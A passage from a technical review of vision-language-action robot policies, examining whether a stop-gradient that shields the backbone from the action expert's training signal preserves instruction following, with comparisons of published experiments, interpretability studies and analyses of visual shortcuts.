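| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Training subtracts the gradient, so $w$ decreases in the first case and increases in the second. The two cases have the same backbone, input and target, and differ only in the expert's random initialization.

If training continues in small steps, it reverses part of the early harm. Starting from $u = -0.5$, $w$ drops to about 0.87, then rises once $u$ is positive. Training ends near $w = 1.20$ and $u = 0.83$, whose product is 1, so the movement is correct. Starting from $u = 0.5$ leads to the same end point. However, $w$ has not returned to 1. If the network also needed $w = 1$ to answer questions about the picture, those answers would be off by a fifth, and the movement error would not show it. With a stop-gradient, $w$ stays at 1 and $u$ goes to 1.

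The same example shows how a stop-gradient can prevent learning. Suppose the pretrained weight is $w = 0$, so that $h$ contains no information about the input. The output is then 0 for every value of $u$, so training the expert doesn't help. Without the stop-gradient, the gradient on $w$ is $-2u$, and $w$ can move away from zero. If an insulated backbone lacks information that the movement requires, it has to learn it from a training signal other than the expert's loss.

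Real backbones have billions of weights, so nobody can calculate by hand how training will change them. Driess and colleagues infer the interference from how well the trained policies perform.

### The loss and the modified attention

In their method, the other signal comes from FAST tokens, the compressed action tokens described earlier. The policy learns from two errors at once. In the notation used above for flow matching, the joint loss is

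$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_j M_j^{\ell}\,\log p_\theta(y_{j+1}\mid y_{1:j}) \;+\; \alpha\,M^{\text{act}}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. The sequence $y$ contains the picture, the instruction and the backbone's target output, which may be an answer to a question, a subtask or the FAST tokens of the demonstrated chunk. The mask $M_j^{\ell}$ is 1 at target positions and 0 elsewhere. The second term is the expert's flow-matching error. $M^{\text{act}}$ switches it off for examples without movements, such as captioned photographs, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

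Nothing in this loss insulates the backbone. The stop-gradient, written sg, is in the attention layers, the only place where the backbone and the expert interact. With $b$ for the backbone and $a$ for the action expert, Driess and colleagues compute the attention weights as

$$\begin{pmatrix}P_{bb} & 0\\ P_{ab} & P_{aa}\end{pmatrix} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\begin{pmatrix}Q_bK_b^{\top} & 0\\ Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top} & Q_aK_a^{\top}\end{pmatrix} + A\right)$$

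and the layer's output as

$$E = \begin{pmatrix}P_{bb}V_b\\ P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a\end{pmatrix}.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. The mask $A$ adds minus infinity wherever attention is forbidden, so the softmax gives a weight of zero there. $P_{bb}$ contains the attention weights among backbone tokens, $P_{aa}$ contains those among the expert's tokens, and $P_{ab}$ contains the weights for expert tokens attending to backbone tokens.

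The operator sg appears twice in the bottom row because the expert's error could reach the backbone through either the keys $K_b$ or the values $V_b$. The operator is not applied to the expert's own queries, keys and values, so these train as usual.

Since the two errors now train separate sets of weights, $\alpha$ matters much less, and the method sets it to 1. Without the stop-gradient, $\alpha$ also determines how strongly the flow-matching error affects the backbone relative to the token-prediction error.

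### Information still flows forward

Knowledge insulation uses a stop-gradient to keep the action expert's gradients out of the backbone, but it doesn't prevent the expert from choosing the target. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a given set of weights, the policy produces the same movement with or without the stop-gradient. The expert still receives the backbone's states for every image patch and word, so an insulated expert can learn to favour the trash like any other.

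Knowledge insulation doesn't make the backbone purely semantic either. FAST tokens encode the same movement that the expert learns to produce, so a backbone that predicts them well has learned about directions, distances and timing. Driess and colleagues intend this. They consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions, because the expert must be able to infer the movement from the backbone's states. A probe that finds the target's position in an insulated backbone may therefore have found part of a motor program that the backbone learned from its action tokens.

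Those tokens also come from the same demonstrations as the expert's targets. When the task is obvious from the scene, a backbone can predict the right tokens without using the instruction, so the token loss alone can teach a visual shortcut. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their insulated policy sometimes ignores instructions, which they suspect is due to correlations in the training data.

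### The experiments by Driess and colleagues

The spoon comparison described earlier also included an insulated policy, which put the spoon in the bin, and quickly. It differs from π0 in three ways, though. Its backbone learned from action tokens, its training data included general vision-language examples, and it had the stop-gradient. To separate these, Driess and colleagues trained several variants on their own data:

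| Variant | Expert's error trains the backbone | Backbone learns action tokens | Vision-language data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | yes | no | no |
| Joint training without vision-language data | yes | yes | no |
| Joint training | yes | yes | yes |
| Insulation without vision-language data | no | yes | no |
| Full method | no | yes | yes |

They also retrained π0-FAST, a version of OpenVLA-OFT and two designs that mix token prediction with continuous generation in other ways. They ran each policy for ten episodes per task on real robots. Most results appear only in charts without printed values, so the comparisons below mostly show which policy did better.

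One task was to open a drawer in an unfamiliar room, put objects from the counter into it, and close it. The insulated policy scored highest. π0 and the jointly trained policy had trouble picking the objects named in the instruction, whereas π0-FAST picked well but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. According to the paper's discussion of language following, the jointly trained policy in this comparison is the version trained without vision-language data.

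When vision-language data were mixed in, the jointly trained policy followed language well on a table-clearing task, even though the expert's error still reached the backbone. The task had 12 objects, and the robot had to sort dishes from trash as instructed. The added data consisted of image captions, questions about pictures and exercises in locating objects, many of them household objects in indoor scenes. In the two-weight example, such data would add a second error that is smallest at $w = 1$. Both errors vanish at $w = u = 1$, so training can settle there without a stop-gradient. Removing the vision-language data hurt language following most in the jointly trained policy, as one would expect if the data were repairing damage from the expert. In the version trained on many robots, joint training still fell short on task completion.

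The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title might suggest. An expert's training signal can harm instruction following, and either a stop-gradient or continued training on vision-language data can prevent much of the harm. These data were also particularly important for picking the right object when a mobile robot had to put away objects absent from its training. Kadam and Parsa report a similar pattern in π0.5's ablations, where web data helped mainly with objects outside the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success.

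Transfusion, one of the mixed designs, generates continuous movements with the backbone's own weights and adds only small new layers for reading and writing actions. It followed instructions better than π0. Driess and colleagues take this as support for the view that randomly initialised weights cause the harm, since Transfusion has far fewer of them.

The paper's printed numbers are less decisive than its charts. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated policy to clear the table about as well. But the insulated policy learned about as fast as π0-FAST, which has no action expert to insulate the backbone from, so most of this gain probably comes from the action tokens rather than the stop-gradient. The full method needs about 20 per cent more computation in training, but the faster learning more than makes up for this.

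On DROID, a public benchmark of tabletop tasks on a real robot arm, the insulated policy scored 0.55 ± 0.09 for task progress, compared with 0.49 ± 0.09 for π0 and 0.45 ± 0.09 for π0-FAST, but these ranges overlap widely.

The difference is even smaller on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, the insulated policy succeeded in 95.6 per cent of episodes and π0 in 95.8. Any damage that the expert's training signal did to π0's grasp of language didn't show here. That may be because the suite has just ten instructions, all in the training data, and even a damaged backbone can learn to tell ten sentences apart. Studies of VLA internals that rely on LIBERO may therefore miss the failures that insulation is meant to prevent.

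### Frozen backbones

Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge completely, but Driess and colleagues report 0 per cent performance when they tried it, citing the drawer and shirt-folding tasks. They explain that vision-language models never saw robot data in pretraining, so their internal states lack information needed to produce the robot's movements. This corresponds to $w = 0$ in the small example, where the expert can't recover information that the backbone doesn't supply.

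Yet NVIDIA keeps the vision-language model of GR00T N1.5 frozen, and the policy works. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, ran it as a baseline on simulated laboratory tasks. It heated beakers in 99.2 per cent of episodes, though it opened doors in only 6.7 per cent and never managed to pour a liquid. Its average of 52.5 per cent was level with π0.5's 52.4. (Fine-tuning for this benchmark may have changed more of the network than NVIDIA's own training did.)

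The difference probably comes from what follows the frozen model. GR00T N1.5 has trainable layers there, which can rework the frozen states before the action module uses them. For instance, they can learn to combine the word for an object with the object's location in the image in a form that suits reaching. In Driess and colleagues' frozen variant, a small expert had to do this. If this explanation is right, frozen states contain enough information about the scene for some tasks, but not in a form that every expert can use.

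The frozen part of GR00T N1.5, like the frozen language layers of GR00T N1, cannot hold anything learned about which object the demonstrations favour, so any such learning must lie in the added layers or the action module. An experimenter who counts the added layers as part of the backbone may conclude that the backbone selects the target, although the pretrained model contributed only general knowledge of words and pictures.

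### LabVLA and FineART

LabVLA uses knowledge insulation. Ren and colleagues first train a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on FAST tokens without the action expert, then add the expert behind a stop-gradient while continuing to train the model on the token losses. LabVLA completed 71.1 per cent of the laboratory tasks, and 70.0 per cent when objects, positions or appearances differed from those in the training data. The next best policy, π0, completed 63.3 and 63.2 per cent, respectively.

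Those margins are weak evidence of what insulation does, because LabVLA also has a different backbone and training data made for laboratories. Ren and colleagues state that training the backbone directly on the flow-matching error made its states less reliable for the expert to attend to, but they report no comparison without the stop-gradient in the main text.

Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, did make that comparison. They started from π0.5 and trained four versions on two-armed manipulation, with and without insulation and with and without subtask training of the kind described for π0.5. Each version attempted six real-robot tasks 25 times, from the same 25 starting arrangements. The overall success rates, in per cent, were:

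| | With insulation | Without insulation |
|---|---|---|
| With subtask training | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| Without subtask training | 26.0 | 17.3 |

Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. With subtask training, insulation adds 3.3 points, which is well within the noise. Without subtask training, it adds 8.7 points, which is suggestive at between 1.5 and 2 standard errors of the difference. Choghari and colleagues conclude that both ingredients are necessary to maintain the pretrained knowledge, but these four figures are too noisy to establish that. Results on single tasks are mixed. For towel folding with subtask training, the version without insulation did better, 44 per cent against 32, with standard errors near 9 points.

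The loss weights may also have biased the comparison. Choghari and colleagues weight the flow-matching error ten times as heavily as the action-token error. This has little effect on the backbone with insulation, but without it, the expert's error sends the backbone a gradient ten times larger than it would at equal weights. A lower weight on the flow-matching error might have narrowed the gap.

In one of their experiments, policies without any insulation had to put a donut into the left, right or middle bin, as instructed. The policy without subtask training succeeded in 32 per cent of 25 attempts, about the same as choosing a bin at random, and every failure was a donut in the wrong bin. The policy with subtask training succeeded every time. So a backbone that receives the expert's training signal can still learn to act on a spatial word, provided that its training includes text that makes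 the word relevant.

### Where blocking the signal helped, and where it hurt

The strongest reported effect of a stop-gradient involves an affordance head, not an action expert. *Wiring Matters* (2026) adds this head, a small network that predicts where in the scene the robot could act, to a VLA. With a stop-gradient between the head and the backbone, the policy averaged 96.2 per cent on LIBERO. Without one, it averaged 85.5 per cent, 7.6 points below the same policy with no head. Success on LIBERO-Object stayed at 100 per cent even without the stop-gradient, and the tasks that suffered most were those where the instruction has to pick out one object among similar ones. Driess and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, and its appearance on LIBERO shows that the benchmark can reveal such damage when it is severe enough.

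Hancock and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most thorough independent test, and its results were mostly unfavorable to insulation. Driess and colleagues had never tried the stop-gradient without FAST tokens, so it was unclear how much each contributed to the benefit. Hancock and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations, in which the backbone either learned action tokens or did not, and the expert's error either trained the backbone ("coupling") or was blocked from reaching it. All four versions were also trained on questions about images and on written reasons for driving decisions. The main experiments concern driving, with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and an expert that outputs acceleration and curvature, whereas most of the evidence in this report comes from manipulation tasks.

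In open-loop tests, which compare a predicted path with a recorded drive, insulated and coupled backbones performed nearly equally when trained on action tokens. Without those tokens, coupling cut the error by 26 per cent on ordinary scenes and 24 per cent on unusual ones. This is roughly what one would expect, because an insulated backbone without action tokens receives no direct training on future movements.

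Coupling did better than insulation in all the closed-loop tests, where the policy's own steering determines what it sees next. When the backbone and the expert trained together from the start, coupling increased progress along the route by about 17 per cent with action tokens and 40 per cent without them. Hancock and colleagues repeated this comparison in robot manipulation, where coupling also improved task progress with and without the tokens. They conclude that whether to insulate should depend on the rest of the training, and that insulation should not be the default.

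The two groups measured different things, so this result does not necessarily refute Driess and colleagues. Route progress and task progress depend on good control, but a policy can control an arm well while reaching for the wrong object. Driess and colleagues' case for the stop-gradient rests largely on whether the robot picked the object it was told to pick. Training the backbone on the expert's error might add useful detail about movement and still weaken the backbone's use of language. Training on vision-language data, which Hancock and colleagues included for every version, should limit that weakening, as it did in the table-clearing task.

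Other groups have also let the action expert's error train the backbone. According to Hancock and colleagues, the developers of Wall-OSS-0.5 found that this coupling gave better actions even when the backbone kept its action-token and vision-language training. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes ERVLA, a policy designed so that its flow-matching error trains the backbone. The backbone also learns to write out reasoning about the task and to predict movements directly. ERVLA succeeded in 86.9 per cent of episodes on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, layouts and wording, and did well on real-robot tasks with ambiguous instructions. This shows that a coupled policy can use language well, although it was not a controlled test of insulation.

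If random starting weights cause the harm, engineers could also train the expert before connecting it. In the two-weight example, an expert that has already reached $u = 1$ makes no error, so it sends no gradient to $w$. *APT* (2026) takes this approach and reports better generalisation to instructions. Its expert first learns to predict movements from images, and language is added afterwards to refine them. A π0-style design preserved this earlier training less well than designs with a looser connection. Because the expert learns what to do in a scene before it receives any instruction, it may well contain some preference among targets from the start.

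Hancock and colleagues included a schedule of this kind, training the expert for 100,000 steps with the backbone frozen. In open-loop evaluation, coupling still helped when the backbone had no action tokens and made little difference when it did. Random starting weights therefore cannot fully explain when insulation helps.

### Which versions of π0.5 are insulated?

Many studies of VLA internals use π0.5, but descriptions of its training differ. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) distinguishes the original π0.5 from the π0.5-KI variant. In the original, the backbone first learns from FAST tokens alone, then trains jointly with the expert, as in π0. In π0.5-KI and the later π0.6, the backbone and expert train in a single phase with the stop-gradient. Driess and colleagues also say the original trains the two jointly in its second phase, but Hancock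 and colleagues list π0.5 among the policies that block the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone.

Findings about the backbone of a fine-tuned π0.5 are findings about an insulated backbone only if the stop-gradient also stayed in place during fine-tuning. Choghari and colleagues started from the π0.5 release in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, and had to add insulation themselves because that implementation didn't support it. Fine-tuning π0.5 on LIBERO with code that lacks insulation lets the action expert's error into the backbone, even if the original developers had kept it out.

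## Do meanings stay in the backbone as robot training goes on?

Driess and colleagues inferred damage to the backbone from their robots' behavior. Other researchers have examined trained backbones directly and compared them with the vision-language models they started from. If training on movements erased the boundary between understanding and control, word meanings should fade from the backbone, or movement information should spread through it. The evidence points to movement information spreading, with little loss of word meanings. It also suggests that a meaning can survive in the backbone without affecting where the arm goes.

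### Word meanings in the weights

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared a trained π0 policy with PaliGemma, the model it started from. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i .$$

Unlike the strengths $f_i(x)$, the value vectors $w_i$ do not depend on the input. A value vector has the same dimension as the states from which the model predicts its next token, so multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives a ranking of the tokens it makes more likely. One vector in layer 14 of PaliGemma makes "mouse", "keyboard", "keys" and the French "clavier" more likely.

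Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of both models and inspected the top 30 tokens of each vector. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of those tokens followed a common pattern. They classed the pattern as semantic unless a shallow rule, such as the same first three letters, explained it. Semantic patterns were about as common after robot training as before. In the trained policy, the top tokens of one vector in layer 15 include "tough" and "strength", and those of one in layer 18 include Spanish given names, which have little relevance to controlling a robot arm.

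Häon and colleagues also counted the action tokens among each vector's top 100 tokens. In both OpenVLA and the π0 policy, action tokens made up at least a few per cent of these in every layer and were most common in the last layer. They conclude that there is no sharp change from processing the task in early layers to processing control in late ones.

Both sides can cite this survey. The concepts needed to represent a goal are still in the backbone, which helps the case for placing the goal there. But movement information sits beside those concepts from the first layer on, so anyone who thinks training spreads the goal can reply that the backbone no longer handles only understanding. The two findings are compatible because the backbone has enough capacity for both kinds of information. PaliGemma's language model has about 295,000 value vectors, and Häon and colleagues estimate that action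 prediction took over fewer than a quarter of those in the policy.

The survey could also miss a modest loss of meaning, because with 180 vectors per model, a rate near one half has a standard error of almost 4 points. And a vector may survive only because it is hardly active on robot data. The training signal that reaches $w_i$ is proportional to $f_i(x)$, so such a vector hardly changes, and this alone may explain why the Spanish names survived.

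The policy in the survey has action tokens in its vocabulary, so it appears to be π0-FAST, which has no action expert. The result applies most directly to backbones that learn from action tokens, as insulated ones do. The original π0's backbone never had to output such tokens, so it could represent movement in a form that this method would miss.

When Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on data from one robot (the DROID dataset), almost all of the most significant changes involved action tokens. Common words from the DROID instructions became 1.2 times as frequent on average. Some of the meanings that remain can still affect movement, since activating vectors for "slow" or "low" changed how the arm moved.

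### How the internal states change

Value vectors show what a network could express. To see what it computes for a given input, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared internal states at three checkpoints: the original vision-language model, the VLA after general robot training, and the VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO. They gave each checkpoint the same pairs of pictures and texts. At every layer they averaged the states of the image tokens, of the text tokens and of both together. Then they compared matching layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA):

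$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

$K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the centred states for examples $i$ and $j$ at one checkpoint, and $L_{ij}$ is the same product at the other. The value is 1 if both checkpoints arrange the examples in the same pattern, ignoring rotation and overall scale, and it falls as examples that were close together move apart.

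Robot training doesn't affect every backbone in the same way. In π0.5, the text states changed far more than the image states. In OpenVLA, the image and joint states changed, but the text states stayed much the same.

The π0.5 result does not necessarily contradict the survey of value vectors, because the same vectors can combine in new ways, and a changed arrangement does not have to mean lost meanings. Shi and colleagues suggest that π0.5 turns its language states into features for controlling the task. If so, instructions that call for similar movements might end up closer together than expected from their wording. CKA cannot confirm this, because it measures resemblance to the old arrangement, not understanding. The comparison also lacks a random-feature baseline, and it used neutral captions ("A photo of a robot ...") instead of the prompts on which the policy acts.

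### The route from the instruction to the arm

Their second experiment says more about where the goal is. Shi and colleagues blocked chosen attention links at all layers and counted successes over 200 episodes per suite. For π0.5, the success rates in per cent were:

| Blocked link | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
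| Expert to instruction words | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Expert to all text tokens | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Expert to image tokens | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text and images to each other, in the backbone | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Text and images to each other, and expert to all text tokens | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the dominant path from images to actions limits the role of language, but the LIBERO-Goal column supports a different reading. Only the instruction identifies the task in LIBERO-Goal, yet the expert succeeded in 96.5 per cent of episodes without access to any text token. The instruction must have reached it through the image tokens, whose states the backbone had already changed in response to the words. When Shi and colleagues blocked the exchange between text and image tokens inside the backbone, success dropped to 11.5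 per cent, close to the 10 per cent a policy would get by performing the same task every time.

So language does affect π0.5's behavior, but it acts early, inside the backbone. This agrees with the patching experiments described earlier, in which the backbone's image states carried a target location. The knockouts alone don't show that the backbone fully determines the target, because the image states might carry only the requested object's name, and the expert might then locate the matching object.

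In the last row, the instruction cannot reach the action expert, but the policy still completed about 70 per cent of the episodes in LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Spatial. The scene alone is often enough to complete the tasks in those suites, so a policy can rely on a visual shortcut instead of the instruction.

A drop in success after a knockout can come from unfamiliar input as well as from lost information. On LIBERO-Long, blocking the exchange between text and images reduced success to zero, but hiding the text from the expert as well brought it back to 71.5 per cent. Text states that have never mixed with the image apparently disturb the expert more than missing text does. Similarly, most of the drop to 39 per cent in the third row seems to come from hiding the tokens that mark the start and end of the prompt, since hiding only the instruction words lowered success by 7.5 points.

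OpenVLA's action tokens instead have to get the instruction from the prompt, because its image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it. Blocking the link between the action tokens and the prompt reduced the success rate to zero in all four suites.

Shi and colleagues also replaced object names in seven LIBERO-Long instructions. Success fell from 90 to 30 per cent when "book" became "mug", but rose from 55 to 60 per cent when "tomato sauce" became "ketchup". Their discussion implies that the simulator kept scoring the original task. If so, "mug" disrupted or redirected many runs, while "ketchup" made hardly any difference.

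### Vision in the deeper layers

In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how deep into its layers a policy still needs the image. They used an object detector to mark the arm, the object and the area where they meet in 1,500 trajectories from BridgeV2, a collection of real manipulation recordings. They then set some or all of the corresponding image tokens to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how far the predicted movement differed from the recorded one.

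Luo and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and their own policy, QwenVLA-OFT. Masking tokens in early layers greatly increased the error, but in the deepest layers even removing all the marked tokens made little difference. Maps of which image patches influenced the movement also became more diffuse with depth. They interpret this as a weakness: the image enters only at the first layer, and its influence fades in later layers.

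The masking result has a less worrying explanation. By the deeper layers, the tokens that produce the movement have already attended to the image many times. If they already contain the object's location, deleting the image tokens afterwards should do little harm. Running the same experiment on the original vision-language models would help to show whether robot training causes the fading, but Luo and colleagues only compare layers within trained policies.

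They do have evidence that deep layers could benefit from more visual detail. Their design, which feeds features from a separate vision model into those layers, outperformed earlier policies by 9.0 per cent in simulation and 7.5 per cent on real robots. But this does not show that the backbone no longer represents the target, because they did not change the instruction in the masking test.

### Policies that stop responding to new instructions

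The clearest loss appears after fine-tuning on a few narrow demonstrations. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on one task at a time, using a single instruction and either 100 demonstrations in simulation or 80 on a real arm, then tested it with one word of the instruction changed. A policy trained to "put bread on plate" was asked to put an apple there, and one that had always moved the right cup was asked to move the left. The paper distinguishes concept lock-in, where the policy keeps going for the trained object, from spatial lock-in, where it keeps going for the trained place. Because all the demonstrations share one instruction, imitation training does not penalise the policy for ignoring it.

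Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. The first penalises the image encoder's weights for moving away from their pretrained values. The second, contrastive prompt guidance, works while the robot runs. At each denoising step the policy computes one velocity for the trained instruction and one for the new instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{trained}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{trained}}).$$

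Suppose positive velocities lead to the right cup, the trained instruction gives 1.0 and the new one gives 0.8. If the arm follows either velocity directly, it goes to the right cup, because the word "left" has too small an effect to change the target. With $w = 10$, a value chosen here for illustration, the result is 1.0 + 10 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −1.0, and the arm goes left.

The success counts on new instructions, added up over tasks of the same kind, were:

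| Version | New object or colour (3 tasks) | New place (3 tasks) | Other labelled door (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and guidance | 55 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 13 of 20 |
| Penalty only | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Guidance only | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Frozen image encoder and guidance | 43 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 4 of 20 |
| RETAIN | 9 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 20 |

RETAIN averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. On the trained instructions, every version in the table succeeded in at least 13 of 20 attempts, and usually in 18 or more, so the policies had learned the skills. Huang and colleagues show ordinary fine-tuning, without either remedy, only through example runs and attention maps, so we can't tell from the counts how often it fails.

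Most of the concept lock-in seems to arise in the image encoder, the first part of the backbone. Keeping the encoder close to its pretrained state was nearly enough to restore the response to new objects. A study of only the language layers and the action expert would therefore miss the main source of the lock-in.

Preserving the encoder did not reduce spatial lock-in without guidance, so the lock-in must have another source. The fine-tuning also adjusted the language layers and the action expert through small add-on matrices, and the bias towards the trained place could be in either. The guidance results can't show which, because guidance acts on the expert's final output. When a control run used the meaningless instruction "put mug on write plate", guidance failed and the mug went to the trained plate, which shows that the new words matter.

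These policies make the survey of value vectors look less reassuring. Fine-tuning left the original weights of the language layers in place, so a search for word meanings there would probably find them all, even in a robot that takes the cup on the right when told to take the one on the left.

### Vision-language scores and robot success

If robots made good use of the knowledge in their backbones, a better vision-language model should make a better robot. *VLM4VLA* (2026) tests this by turning different vision-language models into policies with the same method and comparing the policies' success on robot tasks with the models' scores on question-answering benchmarks. Whether the scores predict success depends on the robot benchmark, although the study is known for finding that they do not. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot performs several tasks in a row, success correlated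 strongly with the scores. On tasks from the Bridge collection, the PaliGemma models beat the Qwen2.5-VL models, and on LIBERO-Long the two families performed about equally well.

Policies without pretraining still did much worse. Adding an action expert did not improve results on CALVIN, which *VLM4VLA* attributes to the limits of the backbone.

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes a predictor computed from a backbone's internal states on robot recordings, but it uses only eight of the backbones from that study. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

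A weak correlation could also mean that the robot tasks demand little understanding. *Drop-Then-Recovery* removes whole blocks from trained VLAs, fine-tunes what remains and checks whether performance returns. Language backbones were highly redundant for standard manipulation, while the vision and action pathways tolerated removal much less well. OpenVLA-OFT scored above its original 95.0 per cent on LIBERO after losing half of its language-model blocks. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that meanings survived, because the policy can manage with far fewer language-model blocks. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) therefore keeps the required movement the same and varies only what the robot has to understand in the instruction.

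### What training from rewards changes

Unlike imitation, training from rewards takes the outcome into account, which might give a policy something closer to a goal. Physical Intelligence's method for this, RECAP (*π*0.6*, 2025), gives the policy the outcome as an extra input.

A separate network, the value function, learns to estimate how well an episode will turn out. The method uses it to compute each movement's advantage, meaning how much better the movement was than expected, and reduces this to a yes-or-no indicator $I$. According to *ExToken* (2026), which summarises the method, the policy then learns by supervised training both with and without the indicator, roughly

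$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a\mid I,o,\ell)\big].$$

The data can include the robot's own poor attempts because the indicator marks them as poor. At run time, setting the indicator to "better than expected" favours the movements that worked.

This could matter for the robot that grasped the trash instead of the spoon. A reward that depends on the spoon reaching the bin would penalize the robot for ignoring the instruction and grasping the trash, but a reward given for any object reaching the bin would not.

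An extra input doesn't determine which weights learn to respond to it. The policy builds on π0.6, an insulated model. If reward training keeps the insulation, the backbone would learn to use the indicator through its tokens and the expert through its flow-matching error. The preference for better movements could then end up in either part or in both. However, *π*0.6* mentions that amplifying the indicator during denoising, much as Huang and colleagues amplify an instruction, would not affect the part of the model that writes tokens.

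Häon, Shi, Luo, Grant and their colleagues all examined policies trained on demonstrations, so their results do not show where a preference learned from rewards is stored. The indicator would make this fairly simple to test. An experimenter could keep the picture, the instruction and the starting noise the same, switch the indicator, and copy backbone states from the "better" run into the other. If the indicator enters through the backbone, copying all the states would prove little, because the expert would receive the indicator too. Copying only the states at the image patches would show whether the backbone had already used the indicator to change how it represents the scene.

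## When the instruction and the scene point to different targets, which one wins?

Usually the target learned in training wins, at least in policies fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks. In a typical case, Huang and colleagues trained a robot to take the cup on the right, and it kept taking that cup when asked for the left one. Some policies choose the old target from the scene and hardly respond to the instruction, while others respond to the instruction but go to where the named object stood in training, even if it is now somewhere else.

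### Why imitation training tolerates a visual shortcut

A visual shortcut means choosing the movement from the scene alone because the training scenes gave the task away. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive it from Bayes' rule. With $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the movement,

$$\pi(a \mid v,\ell) = p(a \mid v)\;\frac{p(\ell \mid a,v)}{p(\ell \mid v)} .$$

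The first factor, the scene's default, is how often each movement occurred in such a scene, whatever the instruction. The fraction adjusts that default to the instruction. If each training scene came with only one instruction, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal 1, and the policy reduces to $p(a \mid v)$.

Suppose a scene contains a cup and a plate, and demonstrators always followed the instruction, which was "cup" in 95 of 100 demonstrations and "plate" in five. The default probability of reaching for the plate is 0.05. When the instruction is "plate", this is multiplied by the fraction 1/0.05 = 20, which gives a probability of 1. A policy that fitted the data perfectly would therefore always follow the instruction, even though only five demonstrations were for the plate. If all 100 demonstrations were for the cup, the fraction for "plate" would be 0/0, and the data would not determine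 how the policy responds to that word.

| Demonstrations for "cup" | Probability of reaching for the plate when asked | Information in the words | Training success of always taking the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 1 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 95 of 100 | 1 | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 100 of 100 | undefined | 0 bits | 100% |

The third column is the conditional mutual information between instruction and movement, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the instruction disappear when someone who has seen the image also sees the movement. As Lian and colleagues point out, this can't exceed the uncertainty left after seeing the image, which is zero if the scene alone reveals the task. The mutual information is also the most that a policy can gain in average log-probability, the score that imitation training maximises, by using the instruction as well as the image. This maximum gain is small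 with 95 demonstrations for the cup and zero with 100.

Training on such data neither rewards nor penalises a policy for depending on language beyond what the image already provides, and a pretrained backbone already links words to things. Lian and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that such data prevent a policy from learning any such dependence. How the policy responds when asked for the plate depends on its architecture and earlier training.

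To measure how much the scenes in actual training data reveal about the task, Lian and colleagues trained a policy with a Qwen3-VL backbone and a GR00T-style action module on images alone. Over 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6 per cent of episodes, against 47.8 per cent for the same design trained with instructions. On LIBERO, the image-only policy scored 90.2 per cent on Spatial, 99.6 on Object and 86.0 on Long, close to the scores with language. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, it scored only 9.8 per cent, against 97.4 with language.

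These figures show how well the scene predicts the task, but not whether the policy trained with instructions ignored them, since a policy that uses instructions can get the same score. Another experiment suggests that such policies do use them. After training on real recordings, the image-only policy succeeded in almost no episodes in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. A comparable policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2 per cent, so it was not relying on the scene alone.

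### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took policies trained with language and removed the instruction at run time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1 to 69.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9 to 51.7 for π0.5 and from 94.2 to 18.5 for π0. The paper describes all three policies as retaining high performance, which doesn't fit the π0 result. Part of each drop may have occurred because a missing instruction is an unfamiliar input.

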